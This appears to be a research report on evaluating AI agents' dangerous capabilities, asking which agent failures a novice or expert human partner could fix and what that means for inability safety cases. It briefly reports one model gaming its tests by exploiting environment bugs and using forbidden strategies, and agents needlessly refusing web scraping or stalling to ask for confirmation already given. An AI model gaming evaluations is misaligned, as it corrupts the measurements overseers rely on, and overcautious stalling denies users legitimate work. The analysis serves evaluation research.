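# Which AI agent weaknesses a human partner can make up for, and which remain

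## Why an agent's failure may not carry over to a person using the same model

Developers of advanced AI models and government institutes test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or making a biological weapon. In many of these tests, the model works alone with a task, some tools and a budget, and the testers record whether it finishes. A failure gives the developer a reason to regard the model as safe to release. But a person trying to do harm could read what the model does, correct it and try again. How much this help would change the result depends on why the model failed. The cause can be anything from a mistyped command to a plan that could never have worked.

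### Agents, tests and safety arguments

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It takes an action, such as running a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, add that an agent pursues its goals "with little to no human oversight". Their definition therefore excludes a close human partner.

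The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold has to pass that text to a program and return the program's output. The choice of scaffold affects test scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a plain loop, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third made the model write a whole plan before using any tool. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software defect, and by 14 points when those runs counted as wrong. For GPT-5.5 the gap was only 6 points. The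 plain loop also had a somewhat different set of tools, which makes the comparison less clear. Still, agents using the two more structured scaffolds recovered more often from errors in the middle of a run on the harder questions, so some of what looks like a model's weakness is a weakness of the software around it. The results also contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

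A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Testers cannot ask for the harmful act itself, so they use safe proxy tasks that require the same skills. In computer security, the usual proxy is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which solving a problem reveals a hidden text string that proves success. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists three settings for such tests: the AI system works without human involvement, it works under a person's oversight, or people use it and the testers measure what those people achieve.

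That last setting measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available means. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists those means as open-source documents, search engines and ordinary software. A model that recites a textbook, for example, gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. An uplift trial compares people who have access to a model with people who do not, and the better trials assign people to the two groups at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting uses of the word "uplift" from several organisations and objects that it presupposes an improvement, when access to AI may also leave performance unchanged or lower it. From here on, this report also uses the word for zero or negative effects.

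Some developers define their danger thresholds in terms of uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose threshold for weapons of mass destruction is "material uplift" that would enable a person without subject expertise to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The same developer's hacking threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. Both thresholds describe a person using a model, but they assume different levels of expertise.

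A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Aviation, nuclear power and the railways have long used safety cases, and according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) they have become prominent in the safety policies of leading AI developers. An inability argument is the part of a safety case which claims that a model lacks the capability to cause a given harm, "even absent any safeguards" (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, 2024). A model's refusals and filters on its output therefore can't support this claim.

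*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard form of the argument. A team of testers first identifies strategies that users or AI systems could use to cause unacceptable harm. The team then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do, and shows that the system fails these tasks even after being trained on them. The argument also assumes that this training reliably brings out what the system can do, that the system will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the testers are about as good as users at finding harmful strategies.

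The first step of an inability argument concerns users, but the tests measure the system. Similarly, the sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats a system as safe because it could not cause serious harm "even if it attempts to", which refers to attempts by the system, not by a user. The argument therefore needs a reason to believe that when the model fails the proxy task, a person using it would fail at the real one. Tests of agents working alone do not provide that reason. METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, acknowledged in its protocol for autonomous capabilities that models unable to carry out substantial computer tasks on their own "can still pose serious risks". Yet many people assume, without saying so, that a person would fail where the model does, since, as AISI observes, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly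 making an inability argument.

### Two failures with one data file

An invented example shows how much the missing connection can matter. A city library service has thirty branches, and ten of them began opening on Sundays in the spring. The service gives an agent a file of monthly loans and asks whether Sunday opening increased lending.

In one run, an agent has to read a file whose columns are separated by semicolons, but it wrongly runs the file-reading program with the option for commas. The program returns an error message. The agent repeats the command, gets the same message, reports that it cannot read the file, and stops with most of its budget unused.

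In another run, the agent reads the file without trouble but makes the comparison error. It finds that the Sunday branches lent an average of 13,000 items in the month after the change and the other twenty an average of 10,000, and it reports that Sunday opening raised lending by 30 per cent. But the service had chosen ten of its larger branches, which lent more than the others long before the change. A sound analysis would compare the change in their lending with the change at branches of similar size that stayed shut on Sundays. Suppose average lending went from 12,800 to 13,000 at the Sunday branches and from 12,700 to 12,900 at the similar branches. Both groups rose by 200, so the file contains no evidence that Sunday opening had any effect.

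The option error is an execution failure, in which the agent chooses a sound step but carries it out wrongly. Here, it was right to read the file but got the syntax wrong. The comparison error is a cognitive deficit, a failure of understanding, which can be a flawed plan, a wrong diagnosis of an error or poor judgement about what matters. When the agent works alone, a marker who looks only at the final answer scores both errors the same way, as failures.

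A novice partner lacks the skills that the task itself demands, but an attentive one who knows no statistics can still read the error message, open the file, see the semicolons and tell the agent about them. The comparison error produces no message, only a plausible figure that the novice has no particular reason to doubt. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, makes the novice even less likely to question it. The novice may even end up worse off, holding a wrong answer with more confidence than a person working alone would have had.

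An expert partner, who has the skills the task demands, will probably ask how the service chose the ten branches, and can then fix the error in a sentence. But an expert who reads only the headline figure is in much the same position as the novice.

An agent's early failure can hide a later one. Suppose the service runs the agent a hundred times. Fifty runs stop at the option error, thirty reach the comparison error and twenty give the right answer, so the agent alone succeeds 20 per cent of the time. A novice who can fix the option but not the comparison would raise this to 70 per cent only if the agent then chose the right comparison in all fifty stopped runs. But the agent chose well in only twenty of the fifty runs that got past the option error. If the stopped runs went the same way after the novice's correction, twenty would succeed and thirty would meet the comparison error, so the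 novice and the agent together would reach 40 per cent.

In general, let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent gets past the file unaided and *q* the share of those in which it then chooses the right comparison. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that the partner notices and fixes the option error and the comparison error. If the two stages are independent and the partner never spoils a good run, the joint success rate is

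(*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*) × (*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

Here *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.4. The novice has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives 0.4. An expert who catches everything reaches 1, and one who checks only half the comparisons reaches 0.7.

Uplift also depends on how well each person would do without the agent, so these rates alone do not measure it. Suppose that with only a spreadsheet and a search engine, novices get the answer right 30 per cent of the time and experts 95 per cent.

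| Who does the analysis | Success with the agent | Success without the agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (agent alone) | 20% | – | – |
| Novice | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Expert | 100% | 95% | 5 points |

The agent raises the novice's success rate by ten points, even though it does worse alone than the unaided novice. A tester who compared only their solo scores would wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't help. The expert corrects every one of the agent's errors but gains less, because the expert hardly needed the agent. Had the novice's unaided rate been 50 per cent, the same agent would have lowered it by ten points. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that an agent's score does not determine uplift, even when the tester knows exactly why each run failed.

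### What a partner absorbs

A human partner makes up for a model's weakness only if they both notice it and correct it well enough for the joint task to succeed. A novice might be able to compare branches of similar size if told to, but never suspect that this was needed. An expert who could spot the flaw might not read far enough to see it. Because the same weakness can disappear with one partner and persist with another, a claim that a person could make up for a model's failures has to state which person.

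One open question is which weaknesses human partners actually make up for. The library example suggests that novices make up for execution failures and only experts make up for cognitive deficits, but the example was constructed to produce that result. Real novices may miss a simple fix because the screen is full of unfamiliar output, or they may catch a conceptual error by asking the agent to check its own work.

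The line between execution and understanding may also be too unclear to argue from. The sorting in the library case agrees with METR's guidelines (2024), which class giving up with budget to spare as "spurious", meaning easily fixed and no reflection of underlying capability, and a lack of domain knowledge as "real". But the option error is hard to classify. The agent may have passed the wrong option by accident, or it may have read the message as proof that the file was damaged, which is a wrong diagnosis and so a failure of understanding. The transcript, the step-by-step record of the run, may fit both readings. The comparison error is also open to doubt. If one more sentence in the instructions, telling the agent to find out how the branches were selected, would have prevented it, the error may reflect the scaffold as much as the model.

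A developer who wants to use an agent's failures in an inability argument needs good answers to both questions. If the failures are cognitive and novices cannot make up for them, they support a claim about novices, which may be enough for a threshold that concerns people without expertise. They support much less if the threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker, who may know enough to correct the model. If most of them are execution failures, they support neither claim until someone has fixed them and seen what the agent does next.

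Each kind of evidence shows only part of whether a person can make up for an agent's failure. Theoretical work offers criteria for sorting failures but doesn't observe human partners. Transcripts show where an agent went wrong, but seldom what it would have got wrong next if that mistake had been corrected. Experiments in which a person or a program supplies the missing part do show what happens next, but the experimenter has already noticed the problem. Randomised trials measure the combined effect of noticing and correcting by comparing what people achieve with and without a model. Their averages can hide large gains or losses in some groups, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns. Laboratory trials can also reveal a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill or judgement that is hard to put into words and that people usually learn by practice or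 from one another. Watching the participants may teach as much as their scores, as it did in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot too small to give a statistically significant result. Comparisons with AI working alone show whether the person helps or hinders. Records of real work show where users step in, but usually have no control group. Much of that work is also harmless, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* cautions that findings from benign tasks do not readily carry over to malicious ones.

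## How to tell a mistake anyone can fix from a lack of understanding

METR's 2024 guidelines, which sorted the two errors in the library example, appear to be the first detailed rules for deciding which of an agent's failures count against it. A small team of testers has about a month to bring out what a model can do, by training it further, rewording its instructions or improving its scaffold, whereas users can keep trying for as long as they have the model. METR therefore wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of extra work, without asking the testers to do all that work first. Testers prepare the agent on one set of tasks and score it on another. They read every run that falls short and treat each failure according to how easily more work would remove it.

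### METR's three kinds of failure

| Kind | What marks it | Examples | Handling on the scored tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A little training, a change to the scaffold or a bug fix would remove it, and the fix would work on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the task instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; the agent submits an unchecked answer with budget to spare | Fix the cause and rerun, patch the run and let it continue, or count it as a success |
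| Real | No obvious fix exists, and the model may not easily learn the skill | The model reasons wrongly about a hard technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to cure it on the practice tasks |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may cause trouble on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget; it overuses one tool | Treat it as spurious, or try a fix on the practice tasks and leave what remains |

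Spurious failures include bugs, gaps in general knowledge and failures of disposition, METR's term for failures that come from a model's habits rather than the limits of its ability. Some habits look like incompetence, such as doing half of a task and suggesting that someone else finish it, waiting for an approval nobody will give, or deciding that a hard task must contain a mistake. METR counts such a habit as spurious if it could be both detected and corrected by an attentive person who can follow complex instructions but has no domain expertise or special knowledge of the task, in effect a novice partner. METR adds that a language model (GPT-4, at the time) should be able to learn to spot examples accurately, and that the failure should recur and mostly go in the same direction.

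The condition about direction matters because a standing instruction can reduce a consistent bias. If an agent always underestimates how much of its budget a job will use, for example, it can be told to allow for more. An agent that guesses too high on one task and too low on the next has no such bias to correct, and METR classes its errors as real. The difference between these agents appears only over many runs, so you can't tell them apart from one transcript.

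Missing knowledge can be either a spurious or a real failure. METR treats the gap as spurious if one passage of text, added to the instructions for every task, would supply the missing facts, such as today's date or how the agent's tools work. If the agent needed a hint that applies to only one task, the failure is real. In the library example, the agent's ignorance of the file-reading option would therefore be spurious. Not knowing that the service had chosen ten of its larger branches would be a real failure, because that fact concerns only that task, but an expert partner could supply it in a sentence. METR's testers need a remedy that works on all tasks, while a partner only has to help with the current one, so a partner can easily make up for some of METR's "real" failures.

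METR wrote the rules for a protocol about systems that could complete harmful tasks from start to finish without a person being the bottleneck, so it did not have human partners in mind. The protocol excludes the risk that a model's advice enables more people to do harm. The attentive person in the test is an imaginary judge who helps testers sort failures. This judge already knows that the run failed and is looking for the reason, but a partner in the middle of a task may not know that anything is wrong. The test identifies failures that a novice could correct, but it does not measure how often novices would correct them.

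METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure are "natural clusters" or behave as expected, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The distinctions between its categories can be subtle. Giving up on a task with budget to spare is a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on one approach is a tradeoff. Dropping the task for some other goal out of habit is also spurious, while getting distracted from the goal is a real failure.

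METR warns that testers will underestimate a model if they mistake a spurious (easily fixed) failure for a real one, and overestimate it if they mistake a real failure for a spurious one. The rules lean towards overestimating, since testers are not allowed to use their discretion over reruns to lower the total score. That is sensible in a test for danger, where missing an ability is the worse mistake. But it also means that the share of failures classed as spurious probably overstates how many a novice would fix.

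### How METR has used the rules since

METR tried out the categories on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. METR also sorted them by theme, attributing 43 to bad reasoning, 25 to a badly flawed plan and 12 to misreading the result of an earlier action. These three themes all sound like cognitive deficits, but they cover 80 mistakes, so METR must have classed at least 12 of them as spurious or as tradeoffs.

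METR found that GPT-4o sometimes jumped to a conclusion just before submitting an answer, with nothing in its earlier reasoning to support it. METR showed 20 such cases to GPT-4-Turbo, a weaker model, and it recognised the unsupported step in all of them. Spotting such a jump requires following the reasoning, which is much easier than solving the task. A novice partner who reads the agent's reasoning might therefore catch this kind of mistake, but not the library's comparison error, because the reasoning there looks orderly.

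The proportion of spurious failures also depends on how well the testers know the model. OpenAI (2024) reported in its system card for o1, which describes the model's safety tests, that METR judged about 70 per cent of the failures it saw to be probably spurious, including failures to use tools correctly. METR did not know which tool-use format OpenAI had trained the model on, so some of those failures may have come from a mismatch between the model and the scaffold that a better-informed tester would have avoided.

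METR called the guide version 0.1 and hoped to improve it step by step. It does not appear to have published a revised set of categories, and its recent reports use the word "spurious" differently. In a November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, METR used it for failures caused by broken or ambiguous tasks rather than by the agent. The report estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Leaving out seven defective tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had looked for defects only in failed runs, so a faulty task that gave the agent an undeserved success would have stayed in.

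By June 2026, METR (2026) had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. Scoring cheating as failure, METR's usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while scoring it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR regarded neither figure as a robust measurement. Cheating is neither an execution mistake nor a lack of understanding, since the agent did not slip and may have understood the test better than its designers did. Because the failure comes from a scoring decision, it is not evidence that the model lacks the ability the task was meant to measure.

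### Where other researchers draw the line

Other researchers use their own categories, and they disagree about how to classify ordinary mistakes. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark, separates failures of understanding, approach and execution. It instructs the language model that sorts the failures to ask whether a domain expert would have avoided the mistake and, if so, to class it as a gap in domain knowledge. Execution failures are runs in which the approach was sound but the implementation was flawed, including output in the wrong format. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, instead classes a wrong output format or an invalid use of a tool as a decision failure. Its execution failures are those in which agents run out of time, turns or working memory. The mistyped option in the library example would probably be an execution failure under the first scheme and a decision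 failure under the second.

The order in which a researcher applies the categories can matter as much as their definitions. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) sorted about 2,100 failed agent runs into four classes, one of them for lack of capability. When the check for time limits came before the check for capability, the paper attributed 17.3 per cent of the failures to a lack of capability, the smallest share of the four. When the capability check came first, the figure was 24.3 per cent, the second largest. About 150 runs met the conditions for more than one class, so their classification depended on the order of the checks.

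*ProbeAgent* (2026) provides some evidence for METR's doubt about natural clusters. It sorted the same 961 failures in two ways, into eight fixed categories and into groups based on detailed descriptions of what went wrong. The fixed category for incomplete work held 264 failures, which the detailed method spread over 163 groups. In one failure mode, the agent kept researching until the run ended and never created the required file. The largest group from the detailed method had only 11 failures. A finer method will always produce more groups, so these results don't rule out broader clusters, but they do suggest that a label such as "incomplete" combines failures that need quite different remedies, only some of which a novice could supply.

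Percentages of "execution failures" are therefore hard to compare across studies. It is more useful to ask, for each kind of failure, whether a particular partner would notice and could repair it.

### A simple model of noticing and repairing

The following model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Sort an agent's failed runs by the kind of fault that stopped them. For each kind *k*, let *f* be its share of the failed runs, *n* the chance that the partner notices the fault, and *r* the chance that the partner can repair it once they have noticed it. The share of failures that the partner absorbs is then

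absorbed share = Σ *f*ₖ × *n*ₖ × *r*ₖ.

The library example used a single probability for both noticing and fixing a mistake. This example uses *n* × *r* instead, because a partner may be good at one and poor at the other. Suppose 100 runs failed, 60 because of execution failures, 25 because of flawed plans and 15 because the agent relied on a plausible but false fact.

| Fault | Failed runs | Novice notices, repairs | Novice absorbs | Expert notices, repairs | Expert absorbs |
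|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution failure | 60 | 0.9, 0.9 | 48.6 | 0.95, 0.95 | 54.2 |
| Flawed plan | 25 | 0.4, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.8, 0.7 | 14.0 |
| Plausible false fact | 15 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7, 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Total | 100 | | about 51 | | about 77 |

Nearly all the failures the novice makes up for are execution failures. The expert is only slightly better at fixing those, and most of the 26 additional runs the expert rescues had failures involving plans and facts.

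The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a perfect alarm would help a novice. If the alarm sounded whenever the agent went wrong, the novice would notice every fault but be no better at repairing them, and would absorb about 61 runs instead of 51. The novice would still have to find a better plan after learning that the current one is bad.

How many failures a human partner can make up for also depends on the mix of faults. If a better scaffold removed most of the slips, every hundred remaining failures might consist of 20 execution failures, 45 flawed plans and 35 false facts. The novice would then make up for about 20 of the hundred, and the expert about 63. There might be far fewer failures overall, but a larger share would be beyond a novice. An estimate of what novices can make up for, taken from an older agent that often mistyped commands, could therefore be badly wrong for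 its successor.

The model leaves out the harm a partner can do. A novice who distrusts a sound plan may talk the agent out of it, and the sum has no term for runs that would have succeeded without the person's interference.

### Faults that hide other faults

The totals of 51 and 77 are upper limits because, in the model, a run counts as a success once the partner has repaired the fault that stopped it. A later fault may still spoil the run, as in the library example. METR's options for spurious failures include counting the run as a success, which assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong, and patching the run and letting it continue, which tests that assumption.

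METR tried the second option with GPT-4o. It took ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, went back to the point of the mistake, and resampled the agent's action until it avoided the mistake. The run then continued, and METR did the same whenever the mistake recurred. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent began repeating the same or nearly the same action until its budget ran out. Ten runs chosen for one type of mistake can't give a general rate, but they show that an agent may fail for another reason once the first mistake is fixed.

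Many tallies of failures cannot separate mistakes anyone can fix from a lack of understanding, because they record only one mistake per run. *Aegis* (2025) analysed 142 failed runs and recorded only the first subtask that went wrong in each, which is reasonable because an early mistake can make every later step incorrect. METR's annotators also recorded one mistake per run. Both methods help to find what stopped an agent, but the resulting percentages cover only the mistakes that came first or mattered most. A partner who fixes those may find a different mix of mistakes.

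In the invented example, suppose half of the runs with a repaired execution failure would succeed and the other half would then run into a flawed plan. The novice has an 8 per cent chance of absorbing a flawed plan, so the novice's total drops from 51 to about 28. The expert has a 56 per cent chance and drops from 77 to about 65. Masking lowers the novice's total more because the hidden faults are mostly ones that novices can't repair.

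### The partner who needs the model least

As in the library example, an expert can make up for the most agent failures but could often have done the task alone. In its account of o1, OpenAI found that the model could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat, but judged the risk limited because such experts already have significant domain expertise. For people without expertise, its reason was that making such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model cannot replace.

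Success rates do not capture everything an expert gains, however. Suppose an analyst answers questions like the library's correctly on nearly every attempt but needs a working day for each. If an agent drafts the analysis, the analyst might need only an hour to check and correct it. The analyst would then finish eight questions a day, but a trial that scored only correctness would show no uplift because the success rate had not changed. The gain shrinks if careful checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, which is more likely when the agent's errors are subtle. For some harms, such as attacks on many computer systems, the number of attempts may matter as much as the skill behind each one.

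### Can ability be separated from its exercise?

The sums above depend on the assumption that a slip in carrying out a step differs from a lack of understanding. Linguists and philosophers have debated versions of that distinction for decades. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Noam Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of it, which distraction, slips and limited memory distort. For example, a tired speaker who loses the end of a sentence still knows the grammar.

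Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applies this distinction to AI. A machine that fails where a person succeeds may lack the ability, or it may be working under a constraint that the person does not face. The same caution applies to human failures. Some image-recognition systems confidently label pictures as familiar objects when people see only meaningless patterns, which seemed to show that the machines see completely differently from people. But when Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people a choice of labels and asked them to guess which one the machine had picked, people guessed correctly far more often than chance would predict. Firestone advises putting people and machines under the same constraints before comparing them.

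His argument supports a distinction between what a system can do and what it does on a given occasion, and METR's practice of patching a fault and seeing what happens next is one way to apply it. It gives less support for drawing the line in any particular place. Chomsky treated memory limits as a matter of performance, whereas METR counts trouble with information from earlier in the run as a real failure. Chomsky's version is the better guide here, because a partner can make up for that failure by reminding the agent of what it found an hour ago. Linguists also had an independent description of competence, a grammar, but nobody has a comparable description of what an agent knows, so testers have to infer its competence from the same performance they want to explain.

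Gilbert Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) argues against the idea that doing something intelligently means first considering the right principles and then acting on them. A person can also consider principles well or badly, and if doing that well required first considering further principles, and so on, nobody could ever begin. Ryle also imagines a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and maxim he can think of. The pupil memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim applies to the position.

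Ryle's argument undermines a clean split between execution and understanding. He does separate knowing facts from skill in using them, and a model that can recite a correct procedure and still misapply it resembles his chess pupil. But defining an execution failure as a sound step badly carried out assumes that understanding chooses the step and execution merely delivers it. Ryle rejected that picture and held that the way someone carries out a step is part of their understanding of it. On his view, an agent that repeats a failing command without reading the error message shows poor judgement in the act itself, even if no separate plan is at fault. His argument also suggests why a novice is so unlikely to repair a flawed plan, since telling someone the right principle does not give them the skill to apply it.

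Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) replied in *Knowing How* that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". On their account, to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for oneself to do it. They answered Ryle's regress by denying that people must consider a fact before they act on it. Someone who turns a doorknob acts on the knowledge that turning it opens the door, without first thinking about that fact. They also held that a person can know how to do something without being able to do it, as when a master pianist loses her arms and still knows how to play.

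If Stanley and Williamson are right that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, an agent that does not know the option for semicolons lacks a fact, and the line between execution failures and failures of knowledge becomes less clear. Knowing how to do a thing would still differ from being able to do it, so an agent may fail without being ignorant of anything. Their account also has a weak point that matters for human partners. A learner who watches a cyclist and hears "that is a way for you to ride" knows the relevant fact and still falls off. Stanley and Williamson explain this by adding that the person must grasp the way under a "practical mode of presentation". John Koethe (2002) and other critics objected that this brings back Ryle's knowing how under a new name. Both sides accept that hearing the right words may not be enough, which is a reason to estimate *r* separately from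 *n*.

### Tacit knowledge in laboratories and weapons programmes

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued more broadly that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit skill, since someone has to recognise when a rule applies. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he gave the physical rule that a cyclist's steering obeys, which relates the curve of the path to the angle of tilt and the speed. Few cyclists know it, and knowing it would not keep a beginner upright. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His work supports the idea that some weaknesses will remain after any amount of advice, but it undermines separating skills from rules and facts, because on his view every use of a fact involves skill.

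The sociologist Harry Collins made the idea easier to apply to particular cases. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he followed British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found that no team succeeded from published accounts alone, and that the successful teams had personal contact with people who had already built one. Nobody thought to mention some important details, such as the length of an electrical lead, and a builder could copy a working arrangement without knowing why it worked.

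In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, because they keep it secret, assume that others already know it, or do not realise that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, as in riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working among its members, as drivers learn a city's unwritten traffic conventions.

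In the notice-and-repair model, the difficulty with relational knowledge lies almost entirely in noticing the problem. Once somebody mentions the length of the lead, a novice can shorten it. A language model may do well here because it has read a great deal of informal writing in which practitioners complain about such details, though that writing can't include details nobody has recognised. With somatic knowledge, the weakness to make up for is the person's, because an agent that gives advice in text has no hands and the person has to carry out the step. Laboratory trials with novices test whether the model's advice can make up for that weakness. Collective knowledge is the hardest for a lone novice to supply, since the novice belongs to no community that could teach it. Collins's division supports a split between what a partner can fix once told and what a partner cannot, but this differs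 from the split between execution and understanding, because explanation fixes neither a trembling hand nor a missing convention, and only the missing convention is a lack of understanding.

Nuclear weapons programmes show how much highly motivated people can learn from documents. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American designers, who described a craft that newcomers learned over years from experienced colleagues. Computer programs could not replace designers' judgement about which simulations to trust. Later programmes were no faster than the first. The United States needed about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union, whose spies had supplied a detailed account of an American design, took about four years after the war, and Britain, some of whose scientists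 had worked at Los Alamos, took more than five. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the ability to make nuclear weapons could fade until someone had to reinvent it.

This history supports the claim that explicit knowledge is not enough, but the dates alone are weak evidence because each country had a different budget and had to produce its own nuclear material, which took much of the time. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledged that a later team could buy ready-made much of what the first team had to invent. The designers' testimony does not support a clean split between understanding and execution. What they called judgement included knowing which result to believe and how a real component would behave, and they could not have sorted it into those two categories.

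In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the weapons proliferation scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared state programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, with that of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She argued that a lack of expertise and poor organisation held programmes back more than limited access to materials or information did. Teams held the skills collectively, and written procedures did not transfer them well to another site unless experienced people went too. Secrecy and rigid management kept people from sharing what they knew. Aum had money and scientifically trained members but still failed to produce an effective biological weapon.

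Her cases support a distinction between having information and being able to use it, but they also suggest that the notice-and-repair model is too simple in assuming a single partner. A well-run team may notice a fault that each member would have missed alone, and a badly run team may never consult the expert it has. Her evidence is limited to a small number of programmes, most of them secret and all of them older than language models. A model that answers questions at any hour might replace some of the colleagues whom these programmes kept apart, but historical evidence cannot show how many.

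## What failed runs show when their transcripts are read

Researchers have read the transcripts of hundreds of failed runs, mostly in programming and in simulated attacks on company networks, to find where each went wrong. Those who studied software repair mainly blamed the agents' reasoning, while those who studied network attacks more often blamed faulty commands and poor record-keeping. Most wanted to improve agents rather than learn what a human partner could fix, so the judgements below about novices and experts are inferences from the failures they describe.

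### Everyday programming tasks

In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) gave 34 small tasks to three agent scaffolds, each tested with GPT-4o and with the smaller GPT-4o mini. The tasks involved collecting data from web pages, analysing data and handling files. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. They read the logs and sorted the failures by whether they arose in planning the task, executing the plan or producing the response. The paper describes 19 causes but doesn't give the share of failures due to each. The table groups the causes under nine headings and adds a judgement about each kind of partner.

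| Phase | What went wrong | Could a novice absorb it? | Could an expert absorb it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Steps that do not suit the task | Rarely, since this means judging the plan | Yes, if they read the plan |
| Planning | Repeating a step that has already failed | Can notice it, but may have no alternative to suggest | Yes |
| Planning | Steps that the agent's tools cannot carry out | Only after they fail | Usually, before they fail |
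| Execution | Not using a tool that would help | Only if they know the tool exists | Yes |
| Execution | Faulty code | Sometimes, if it stops with a clear error message | Usually |
| Execution | Missing software package or file | Usually | Yes |
| Response | Losing earlier parts of a long conversation | Yes, by reminding the agent | Yes |
| Response | Answer in the wrong format | Yes, and a person may not care about the format | Yes |
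| Response | Running out of turns | Can allow more turns, which may not help | Can change the approach |

A human partner could easily have prevented some of these failures. One planner stopped to ask the user to confirm a method that the instructions had already specified, and the run stalled because nobody was there to answer. Lu and colleagues think that requests like this, together with refusals to collect data from websites, explain why GPT-4o did worse than its smaller version. GPT-4o succeeded in 46 of its 102 runs, and GPT-4o mini in 54. A partner who answered the questions might have reversed that ranking, although the refusals would have remained.

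Another agent had to count the functions listed on a website. It counted every use of a particular HTML tag, but the page also used that tag for other purposes, so the total was wrong. Lu and colleagues class this as an execution failure, but the agent had misunderstood the page. As with the comparison error in the library example, the program gave a plausible figure and no warning. A novice could catch this mistake, though, by counting the functions by hand, which takes patience but little skill. Whether a novice can make up for an agent's misunderstanding therefore depends partly on how easily they can check the answer.

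The phase in which a run ended also doesn't always show why it failed. In one run, a column name in the data file contained an extra space. The agent searched for the column and failed, tried to fetch the whole row and got nothing, and kept trying until it reached its turn limit. Lu and colleagues use this run to illustrate failures in the response phase, but the problem began with the extra space, which a partner might have spotted by opening the file. More turns would probably not have helped. When Lu and colleagues varied the turn limit in one of the scaffolds, success rates rose quickly between three and ten turns and barely changed after that.

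### Flawed reasoning in software repair

In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate how common each cause is. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported faults in real Python projects, each with tests that a repair must pass. Two agents and a tool that follows a fixed sequence of stages, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each solved between 49 and 53 per cent of the faults. At least one tool failed on 329 faults, and Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 150 of these. Four experienced programmers spent about 620 hours reading the records and marked 342 failures, since one run can contain several.

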